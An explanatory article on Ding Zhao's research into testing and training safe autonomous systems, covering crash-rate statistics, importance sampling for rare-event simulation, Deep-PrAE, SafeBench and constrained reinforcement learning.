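# Ding Zhao on safe autonomous systems and guaranteed safe AI

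## Ding Zhao and the problem of measuring rare crashes

Ding Zhao is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to build and test safe autonomous systems, especially self-driving cars. He is best known for accelerated evaluation, a method of estimating how often an automated vehicle will crash. It tests the vehicle in riskier traffic than normal, then corrects for the added risk. He also co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper with seventeen authors on giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees.

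Zhao wrote his dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), at the University of Michigan under Huei Peng, a mechanical engineer who later directed Mcity, the university's centre for connected and automated vehicles. Zhao stayed at Michigan as a research scientist and moved to Carnegie Mellon in 2018, according to *Ding Zhao*, a 2021 Innovators Under 35 award profile from MIT Technology Review. He directs Carnegie Mellon's Safe AI Lab, which lists him as an associate professor and Dean's Early Career Fellow. His home department is mechanical engineering, and the CMU Robotics Institute lists him as courtesy faculty. From 2022 to 2023 he was a visiting researcher with Google DeepMind's robotics team.

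Much of Zhao's work starts from the statistical difficulty of measuring rare failures. In the summary of a National Science Foundation project that ran from 2021 to 2026, he explained that when a failure can do serious harm, the acceptable failure rate is extremely low, so tests under natural conditions produce very few failures to count.

### How many miles would be enough

The obvious way to find out whether a self-driving car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. Let p be the probability that the car fails in any one mile, and suppose that p is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean record would be a strange stroke of luck if p were large, and the usual convention is to reject every value of p under which the record had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives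 solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that a car whose true failure rate was above the bound would have a failure-free record less than one time in twenty.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy institute RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless car must cover 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. That distance would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to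 about 435 million miles.

Estimating the rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true value, at the same confidence, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. A car ten times as safe would have to drive ten times as far to produce those 96 deaths.

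A year later, in the Mcity white paper *From the Lab to the Street*, Zhao and Peng (2017) set a stricter target of 80% confidence that the automated vehicle is 90% safer than human drivers, which they said would take 11 billion miles of driving to meet. They gave no derivation, and the zero-failure formula yields only about 1.5 billion miles for fatalities, so the exact figure deserves less trust than the general point. Either distance is too long for a test programme to cover before the cars go on sale.

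More common outcomes take fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that an autonomous fleet does at least as well would take roughly 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, so even those comparisons were barely possible.

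### What driverless fleets have measured since

They are possible now. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
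|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance still cannot explain a gap that wide, because the exact 95% interval around three observed events reaches only to about 8.8. Missing records are a bigger worry, because Waymo takes this outcome from police reports and marks a crash as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. Even so, it would take dozens of missing cases to close the gap.

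The injury figure depends partly on a correction for unreported crashes. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage would shrink to roughly three quarters, which is still large.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a 4% higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction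 in injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers different years and a different kind of crash. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. Such comparisons are harder to extend to other companies. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the institute argues that America's inconsistent reporting rules make it difficult to compare crash rates accurately.

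Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate outcome because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, which is only a rough guide to city streets, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles of human driving. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five. Results for some rarer types of crash are also inconclusive. For example, Waymo counted 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment where 13 were expected, a difference well within chance.

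All these calculations also assume that p stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, as saying that the inference holds if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Driverless fleets change constantly. In August 2026 Waymo opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas. That summer it was also preparing to run without human specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and fitting its sixth-generation driving system to a new Hyundai model. None of the five areas in the crash data has much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them so far.

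Strictly, the rule of three requires restarting the mileage count with each new software version. Earlier miles count only to the extent that engineering knowledge, not the mileage itself, gives reason to believe the new version is no worse and the new city no harder. Waymo pools all its software and hardware versions in its published results because splitting them would leave too few events in each group. The pooled rate is therefore good evidence about the fleet's past but weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo approves releases using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence assembled before deployment, rather than the pooled rate. It uses the road record as a check afterwards.

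### Proof, scenarios and statistics

Several kinds of safety evidence do not depend on waiting for crashes, and they support different conclusions. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model allows. It gives the strongest result, but it requires a model that is both accurate and simple enough to analyse. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which Zhao co-wrote, notes that this approach does not work for black-box systems, which a tester can run and observe but cannot analyse from within. Testers often face such systems because carmakers keep their control software secret.

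Scenario testing needs no access to the software. A standard test of automatic emergency braking, for instance, puts the car behind a stopped vehicle, a slower one and one that brakes. Engineers can also search for the worst situation a given car might face. Both methods find faults, and Zhao and Peng recommend worst-case tests to manufacturers for that purpose. Neither method gives a crash rate, because neither measures how often its scenarios occur on the road. Worst-case tests are also a poor way to compare cars, because the worst case for one may be harmless for another.

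Statistical estimation yields a crash rate with a margin of error. In simulation, that rate holds only for the traffic the simulator generates. If simulated drivers cut in less sharply than real ones, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error. Simulation removes the cost of fuel, vehicles and drivers, but it does not by itself make crashes less rare.

### Rare events in simulation

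Let X be everything random in a test run, such as the speeds and gaps of the surrounding cars, and let S be the set of values of X that end in a crash. The goal is to estimate μ, the probability that X falls in S. Naive Monte Carlo estimates μ by drawing X from its normal distribution n times and taking the share of runs that crashed.

An absolute error of one in ten thousand would be useless if μ is one in a million, so the error has to be small in proportion to μ. Arief and colleagues ask that the estimate miss μ by more than a fraction ε of its value with probability at most δ. How many runs this takes depends on the relative error, which they define as the variance of a single run's output Z divided by the square of the target:

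RE = Var(Z) / μ².

Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance, then limits the probability of a miss to RE/(nε²). Setting this no higher than δ gives a number of runs that is always sufficient:

n ≥ RE / (δε²).

In naive Monte Carlo, each run outputs 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The variance of this output is μ(1 − μ), so RE = (1 − μ)/μ, or about 1/μ when μ is small. Halving the crash rate therefore roughly doubles the number of runs needed. The same relation holds for road testing, which amounts to naive Monte Carlo with real cars. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from this relation too, with a sharper approximation in place of Chebyshev's inequality.

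Importance sampling is designed to reduce RE directly. The tester draws X from a different distribution q, under which crashes are common, and weights each crash by the likelihood ratio L(X) = p(X)/q(X), where p is now the original density of X. The estimate is the average of L(X) over all runs, with runs that did not crash counting as zero. A situation that is a thousand times more frequent under q than under p gets a weight of one thousandth, so the distortion cancels on average and the estimate is still centred on μ. This holds for any q that can produce every kind of crash that p can, but the variance depends heavily on the choice of q.

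A one-dimensional example shows how much room there is to improve on naive Monte Carlo. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let failure mean X ≥ 4.75. The failure probability μ is then about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one in a million. If the tester wants an estimate within 10% of the true value (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the factor 1/(δε²) is 2,000. Naive Monte Carlo has a relative error of about 983,000, so the formula gives a sample size of about 2 billion runs.

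Now draw X instead from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4.75. Half of all runs fail. The weight for a run that lands at x is exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2), which is about 13 millionths at the threshold and falls quickly beyond it. The failing runs have an average weight of about 2 millionths, and since they make up half the total, the overall average comes back to one in a million. For this choice the relative error has an exact formula,

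RE = exp(4.75²) · P(X ≥ 9.5) / μ² − 1,

with the probability taken under the original distribution. It comes to about 5.4. Multiplied by 2,000, that is about 11,000 runs, fewer than the naive method needs by a factor of roughly 180,000. Chebyshev's inequality is cautious, and a normal approximation would cut both totals about fivefold, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

The example is easy because the tester knows exactly where failure begins and can centre the sampling there. With a car's software, the tester has to work out which combinations of speed, distance and timing lead to a crash, and a poor guess can fail to reduce the relative error or even increase it.

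## Estimating crash rates by simulation, 2015 to 2021

Accelerated evaluation applies importance sampling to the traffic around the car and leaves the car's own software unchanged. Zhao and his colleagues at Michigan first did this in 2015, choosing the amount of added risk by hand. In 2016 they automated the choice. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record how people drive, and fit probability distributions to what they do.
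2. Shift those distributions towards risky behaviour.
3. Tune the shift until crashes are common and resemble the crashes that ordinary traffic would produce.
4. Simulate the automated car in the shifted traffic.
5. Weight each crash by its likelihood ratio to recover the rate in ordinary traffic.

In lecture slides, Zhao (2020) describes this as "skewing" the natural statistics and then "skewing back" the results.

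### Cutting in and following

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) studied human drivers who cut in front of an automated car. The data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which recorded 2,842 vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. Ninety-eight of them carried equipment that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead, and these captured 403,581 lane changes. The model uses the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. It describes each by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Zhao and colleagues fitted distributions to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so that the dangerous cases lie in the tail.

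The ideal sampling distribution would contain only cut-ins that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have a weight equal to the crash probability, so one run would be enough to find it. But nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the crash probability, so the cross-entropy method approximates the distribution. The tester picks a simple family of distributions, here exponential ones, and searches for the member that differs least from the ideal by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

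For an exponential distribution, each round of the search reduces to one formula. Let yⱼ be the reciprocal of the time to collision in run j, Lⱼ the likelihood ratio, and Iⱼ equal to 1 if the run crashed and 0 if it did not. The new mean is

m = Σ LⱼIⱼyⱼ / Σ LⱼIⱼ,

which is the weighted average of y over the runs that crashed. The tester simulates again with this mean and repeats until it settles. For crashes, the study used 500 lane changes per round. The search shifted the time to collision and left the gap almost unchanged, because the car's emergency brake responds to time to collision.

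The simulated car combined adaptive cruise control with an emergency-braking model based on a 2011 Volvo V60. Zhao and colleagues cautioned that the model was not necessarily a good representation of the production system.

Following another car is harder to model, because the driver ahead can brake or accelerate at any moment. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) modelled that driver from 163,332 episodes in 1.3 million miles of the same Michigan data. They used an optimisation program, rather than the cross-entropy method, to find the most likely sequence of accelerations that ends in a crash at a given time. They then sampled around that sequence, drawing the crash time at random. A cruder sampler that spread the accelerations evenly at each step gave no usable crash rate after a million runs.

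The automated car was again simulated, this time with a controller that tried to stay two seconds behind the car ahead. In its typical crash, the lead car sped up, the automated car accelerated to catch up, and the lead car then braked hard. The European safety tests of the time did not include this manoeuvre.

Both studies estimated crashes, moderate-to-fatal injuries and conflicts (cars coming too close to each other). They ran each simulation until the 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate.

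| Study | Outcome | Ordinary traffic | Shifted traffic | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Lane change | Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Lane change | Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |
| Car following | Conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 328 |
| Car following | Crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 |
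| Car following | Injury | 420 million runs | 3,100 runs | 135,000 |

The lane-change factors combine the savings from importance sampling and from skipping uneventful miles. Cars in the Michigan data drove an average of 7.6 miles between cut-ins with a closing gap, and the simulation leaves those miles out. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of runs from about 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, and skipping the uneventful miles accounts for the remaining factor of about 170. The car-following study counts runs, so its factors come from importance sampling alone.

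Zhao and Peng later told a general audience that 1,000 test miles could be equivalent to 300,000 to 100 million miles of real driving. Those figures match the range in the car-following study, which had tested a simulated controller in simulated traffic. They measure how efficient the statistical method can be, and neither study had yet shown such a reduction in test miles with a physical car.

### What the estimated rate depends on

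In both studies, the accelerated estimates agreed with naive Monte Carlo, which is good evidence that the weighting worked. But both kinds of simulation used the same model of human drivers, so their agreement is not evidence that the crash rates were right for real roads.

Because that model fits a single curve to all lane changes, it mainly reflects ordinary ones and can badly misjudge the rare close ones that cause crashes. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, therefore fitted the tail separately and estimated 0.74 crashes per million lane changes. The mileage in the earlier study implies nearly 7 per million, about nine times as many. The new fit may not explain the whole gap, since other details of the simulations may also have differed, but the gap is far larger than the 20% margin within which each study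 calculated its answer.

The better fit also made the sampling more efficient. Huang and colleagues needed 7,840 runs on average, where naive Monte Carlo would have needed 55 million. They describe this as 7,000 times faster, but the speedup is closer to 1,700 times if you count the 24,000 runs used to tune the sampler.

The rates also depend on the simulator, which covered one other vehicle and one kind of encounter at a time. Simulating a lane change does not show, for example, whether a car's camera fails to recognise pedestrians. Zhao's group later studied left turns and pedestrian crossings, but estimating an overall crash rate would require modelling every important situation and how often each occurs.

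Finally, the calculation assumes that people drive around automated cars as they drove around the cars in the recordings. If drivers learn that an automated car always gives way, they may cut in more closely. The weights would still convert the results correctly to the recorded traffic, but actual traffic would be different. Correcting this would require new recordings of people driving near automated cars.

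### How a precise estimate can be half the true risk

Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate even when the traffic model is perfect. In the earlier example, X is normally distributed and the system fails when X ≥ 4.75. Suppose it also fails when X ≤ −4.75, which doubles the true failure probability to about 2.03 in a million. A tester who knows only about the first region would still sample from a normal distribution centred at 4.75.

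A run would have to land 9.5 standard deviations below that centre to reach the second region. The chance of this is about 10⁻²¹, so the tester will almost certainly not see it in 11,000 runs. The estimate settles at 1.02 in a million, half the true risk. The relative error calculated from the runs is still about 5.4, as it was with only one region, so by the usual check the estimate looks accurate to within about 4%.

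The method is still technically unbiased. The rare runs that reached the second region would get a weight of around 10¹⁵, and over an extremely large number of repetitions they would bring the average up to the right value. They also make the true relative error about 8 × 10²⁰, compared with about 490,000 for naive Monte Carlo here. The sampler is therefore far worse than the method it was meant to improve on, and its output doesn't show this.

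Arief and colleagues proved a general version of this result in their 2021 paper on Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE. They defined failure as X ≥ c or X ≤ −kc, with k between 0 and 3, and centred the sampler at c. As c grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the relative error the tester measures grows only in proportion to c. When k is below 1, the missed region is the more likely one, and the error can be much larger than a half. For example, if the second region began at −3.8, the estimate would still be about 1 in a million, when the true probability was about 73 in a million.

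A tester who knows both regions can easily fix this by drawing half the runs from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 and half from one centred at −4.75. The estimate then returns to 2.03 in a million, with the same relative error of 5.4.

The points 4.75 and −4.75 are the dominating points of this failure set, each the most likely way to fail within its region. In more dimensions, when X has a standard normal distribution, a set of dominating points must satisfy a geometric condition. Every failure x must have at least one dominating point a for which

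a · (x − a) ≥ 0.

In other words, x lies on or beyond the plane through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. If the sampler is centred at a, no failure there can have a larger weight than a itself. Covering all the failures in this way prevents the enormous weights that ruined the example.

With a black-box system, the tester does not know how many dominating points there are. The cross-entropy method can miss some if its family of distributions is too simple. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which moves a population of simulated cases through increasingly severe thresholds, can also miss some if it loses a failure region along the way. The lane-change study also used the cross-entropy method, but its results could still be checked with naive Monte Carlo, which is impractical for much rarer failures.

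### Deep-PrAE

Deep-PrAE calculates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it exactly. It first collects runs from any convenient sampler, even a poor one, labels each as a failure or not, and trains a neural network to separate the two. The network will make mistakes, so the method adjusts the boundary until the learned failure set contains every true failure. The resulting set is an outer approximation. It may also include some safe cases, but its probability cannot be lower than the true risk.

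A finite number of runs cannot normally show that a set contains every failure. Deep-PrAE depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. With the coordinates arranged so that larger values are riskier, this means that if x is a failure, any x′ whose coordinates are all at least as large as the corresponding coordinates of x is also a failure.

Anything less extreme than a safe run is therefore also safe. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² and later at 4 m/s², and the automated car avoids a crash. Under the assumption, it would also avoid one if the braking were gentler both times. Each safe run thus shows that a whole box of milder cases is safe. Deep-PrAE moves the network's boundary until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside these boxes. Without monotonicity, a safe run would show only that one point is safe. Failures could lie between two safe runs, and the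 supposed upper bound could be too low.

The method next finds the dominating points of the learned set. The network is piecewise linear, so the set's boundary consists of flat segments, and an optimisation program can find the most likely point in the set. The program then removes everything beyond the plane through that point and searches what remains, repeating until nothing is left. The final samples come from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred at each point found. This stage needs no further runs of the car, since the network classifies each sample as inside or outside the learned set.

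If μ̂ is the reported bound and μ the true failure probability, the guarantee is

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ.

The bound is therefore unlikely to be more than a fraction ε too low. Under some further technical conditions, the number of runs required grows as a power of log(1/μ), whereas with naive Monte Carlo it grows in proportion to 1/μ. If the network is badly trained, the bound is looser but still valid. The conference paper assumes normally distributed inputs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to many other distributions without heavy tails.

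### Tests of Deep-PrAE

The first experiment had two random inputs and two dominating points. It was small enough for Arief and colleagues to calculate the failure probability separately, even in a setting where it was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which used a single normal distribution, found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low but showed a relative error below 5%. Relative error in these experiments describes the final estimate and shrinks as runs are added, unlike the relative error per run used so far. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

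Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true value in every setting, even though it was trained on samples drawn by the faulty cross-entropy method. A cross-entropy method with two normal distributions also did well, but Deep-PrAE does not require the tester to guess the number of distributions in advance.

In a further test, Arief and colleagues made this guess impossible by defining failure as landing outside a five-dimensional ball, which makes every point on the ball's surface a dominating point. The cross-entropy method gave estimates that were too low with 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions, again with a small apparent error. Deep-PrAE still gave valid upper bounds.

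The experiment closest to driving followed two cars for 60 seconds. The car ahead changed its throttle at random every four seconds, for 15 random inputs in total. Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with a simpler method that uses the boxes directly, without training a network. The boxes leave a boundary with many corners, and the simpler method found 5,644 dominating points, while Deep-PrAE found 42. The simpler method's relative error was about three times as high, and its search took four times as long.

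The researchers calculated that Deep-PrAE would need about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to assess whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, while naive Monte Carlo would need 3.7 months. Deep-PrAE's relative error would be around 1%, but that figure measures how precisely the method calculates the bound, not how close the bound is to the true crash rate. The true rate was unknown in this experiment, and naive Monte Carlo had not produced a single crash.

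The automated car in this test followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula, not a learned policy, that sets acceleration from the car's speed, the gap and the closing speed. In one setting its braking was limited to 2 m/s², a fifth of the emergency braking in the lane-change study. In the crash that the longer paper illustrates, the lead car slowed faster than the follower could. Harder braking by the car ahead makes that kind of crash more likely, which is consistent with the monotonicity assumption. But a neural network controller might handle hard braking well and fail at some moderate level that was rare in its training.

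Even for the hand-written rule, the evidence for monotonicity is limited. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of inputs, drawn from five of the 15, and saw the expected pattern, but the conference paper describes the case only as close to monotone. The earlier car-following study also gives some reason for doubt. In that study, an acceleration by the lead car could lead to a crash if hard braking followed, but the same acceleration after the braking would widen the gap again. The assumption requires a fixed direction for each input, but this example shows that which direction is more extreme can depend on what happens at other moments. Arief and colleagues say that the method has no guarantee where monotonicity fails. They suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that restores it, but leave this to future work.

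### Changing the risk at every step

Xu, Huang and colleagues, including Zhao, took a different approach in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021). Their method treats the surroundings as an opponent that acts at every time step. It learns how likely a failure is from each situation, makes the actions that lead towards failure more frequent, and weights each action to correct for the change. They proved that the estimates converge to the true probability when there are finitely many situations and actions. The proof does not cover the version for continuous problems, which relies on learned approximations.

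In one test, a car turned left across the path of another, with a true crash probability of 1.7 in a million. The new method's estimate settled after about 1,000 simulated turns, while naive Monte Carlo would need about 1.76 million to have a 95% chance of producing even one crash. But over five repetitions, the new method's estimates were 1.08 in a million too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.88 in a million. The standard deviation is larger than the true probability, so a single estimate would be only a rough guide.

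The cross-entropy method did worse, and its results were more misleading. It produced crashes more often than the new method, yet its estimate was close to zero every time, with almost no spread. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash, the same failure as in the example with two regions.

The turning car in that test followed its lane at constant speed, and a second test, of a lunar lander, also used a hand-written controller. Only the simplest experiment evaluated a learned policy, for an agent crossing a small grid with a moving patch of lava. The agent failed about four times in a thousand, often enough that naive Monte Carlo could also measure the rate.

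## Training controllers to stay within safety limits, 2018 to 2026

The methods described so far measure a controller's risk without changing the controller. Zhao's lab at Carnegie Mellon also worked on how controllers learn. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy.

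### SafeBench

Xu, Ding and colleagues, including Zhao, built *SafeBench* (2022), a platform for testing learned driving systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They argued that importance sampling and the cross-entropy method had reached their limits with complex learned systems, where they could consistently underestimate the risk. SafeBench searches for dangerous situations instead. It starts from eight types of pre-crash situation that the American road safety regulator has catalogued, such as an unprotected left turn, and sets each on ten routes. Four algorithms then adjust details such as the path of a nearby car. Two search for anything that causes a crash, and the other two also use knowledge of traffic rules and physics.

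This produced 3,140 scenarios. The researchers ran them all on four learned drivers and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the drivers collided.

The drivers had trained in ordinary traffic, and they did much worse in the dangerous scenarios. One trained with the TD3 algorithm scored 0.830 overall in ordinary traffic and 0.518 in these scenarios. The safest, trained with PPO, still collided in 60% of them, and the least safe, trained with SAC, collided in 83%. Xu and colleagues saw a trade-off between driving well in ordinary traffic and coping with danger, but the evidence is thin, because the PPO driver's overall score in ordinary traffic was only 0.014 below the best.

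Some of the drop comes from selecting scenarios that made these same drivers crash. But even before this selection, the scenarios caused a collision in 49% to 73% of runs, depending on the algorithm that generated them. Like other scenario tests, SafeBench can find faults but does not give a crash rate for real roads. It also lets researchers compare drivers on the same hard test.

### A limit on average cost

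The SafeBench drivers lost a fixed amount of reward for each collision. A fixed penalty sets a price, and a policy that collides can still come out ahead if it gains enough elsewhere. Safe reinforcement learning sets a limit instead. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ.

Here J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of a run, and κ is the limit. The totals usually discount each successive step by another factor of γ. If γ is 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37 of a collision now.

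The limit applies to the average across runs. If the limit is one collision per run, ignoring the discount, a policy can meet it by colliding once in every run, or by colliding ten times in one run out of ten and never in the other nine.

Training can favour the second pattern. Suppose a careful policy earns a reward of 100 and never collides, while a reckless one earns 150 and collides ten times. Being reckless in a tenth of runs raises the average reward to 105 and the average number of collisions to exactly one, so it scores better on the stated objective than being careful in every run. Liu, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, proved a general version of this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). If breaking the limit would earn more reward, and policies may mix behaviours in this way, the optimal policy reaches the limit exactly.

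A designer could avoid the problem by giving each run a cost of 1 if it contains a crash and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a crash, and κ could be set to one in a million. But this brings back the difficulty of rare events. If the policy crashes once in a million runs on average, a million training runs have a 37% chance of containing no crashes to learn from.

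*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, 2026) uses a remedy much like accelerated evaluation. A second policy learns to break the limit as often as possible while staying close to the first. Training combines runs from both policies and uses importance sampling to correct the proportions. On Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated tasks, this method had the fewest violations of any method tested, and its reward was close to or equal to the best.

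### Constrained variational policy optimization

The usual way to enforce the limit is to put an adjustable price λ on cost and maximise

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ).

Training alternates between improving the policy under a fixed penalty weight for unsafe behavior and adjusting that weight. The weight goes up when the measured amount of unsafe behavior is above the limit and down when it is below. Researchers call this the primal-dual approach. It can be unstable because the weight responds to violations that have already happened and may overshoot.

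Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Zhao also co-wrote, calculate the price afresh at every update. Their method, CVPO, first samples several possible actions in each situation. It scores them with two learned estimates, Q_r for future reward and Q_c for future cost, and gives each action a weight

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η).

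The number η controls how strongly the weights favour the best action. Both λ and η come from a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve without getting stuck on a solution that is only locally best. A neural network then learns to imitate the weighted actions, and each update can change the policy only by a limited amount.

Suppose a car is equally likely to overtake or wait. Overtaking has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 2, while waiting has an expected reward of 8 and no expected cost. With λ = 3 and η = 2, the exponents are 2 for overtaking and 4 for waiting, so waiting gets about 88% of the weight.

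The researchers tested CVPO on five simulated tasks, such as driving a small robot to a target past moving obstacles, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. CVPO had 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations than methods that need fresh data for every update, while reaching the same reward. Some of that gain comes from reusing old data, but CVPO also stayed within the safety limit better than rival methods that reuse data.

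Once training had settled, CVPO's cost was below the limit in at least three quarters of the measurements. That is better than meeting the limit only on average, but the remaining quarter could still include a run with ten collisions.

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on how unsafe one update can make a policy that starts within the limit:

J_c(new) ≤ κ + [(1 − γ) + γ√(2ε)] · δ / (1 − γ)².

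Here ε is the permitted size of the update, and δ is the largest change in expected cost, in any one situation, when the new policy chooses a single action. If, for illustration, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the factor multiplying δ is about 540. If δ is 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 54. When cost is at most 1 per step, the largest possible discounted total is 100, so the bound gives little information about whether the policy is safe.

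Later papers address the same weaknesses. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also solves a simplified problem before updating the policy, but it makes the policy safer in small steps instead of moving it straight inside the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still lists late correction of violations as a common fault of primal-dual methods. Researchers have also applied constrained training to large models that control robots using images and instructions. *SafeVLA* (2025) reports reducing its measure of such a model's safety violations by about 84%.

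### Disturbed observations

A policy that operates right at its cost limit has no margin for error. In their paper on robustness, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker shifts each of a robot's sensor readings by up to a small fixed amount, without changing its true position or speed. One attack chooses the shifts that maximise cost. Another maximises reward, which also pushes the policy towards behaviour that the limit was meant to prevent.

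The tests used simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the running task, the robot earns reward for speed and incurs cost for crossing a boundary or going too fast. In the circling task, it incurs cost for leaving a safe zone smaller than the circle. The table gives the average cost per run under the reward-maximising attack. Robust training means training the policy under the same attack.

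| Robot and task | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Robust training, attacked | Reward lost through robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 78.8 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 34% |

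The attack raised the running car's reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement. Training with random noise did not protect the car, whose cost under attack was still about 184. Robust training worked far better, but it reduced the reward measured without an attack by between a tenth and a half.

In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the cost-maximising attack is safe against every disturbance of the same size, but the program only approximates that attack. A circling drone trained against this approximation had an average cost of 0.9 under it but 11.2 under the reward-maximising attack, so the program had not found the worst disturbance. The results are good evidence that robust training helps, but they don't provide the guarantee in the theorem.

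### Shields

A shield is a program that sits between the policy and the machine. It checks each action against a model of the surroundings and blocks any that are unsafe according to the model. It works both during and after training, so the policy can learn to avoid accidents without having to cause them.

The classical shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to disaster. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note that this may rule out most actions. A car with such a shield might stay parked, for example. They also proved that once some risk is acceptable, no shield can guarantee that risk stays within the limit without interfering with some safe policies.

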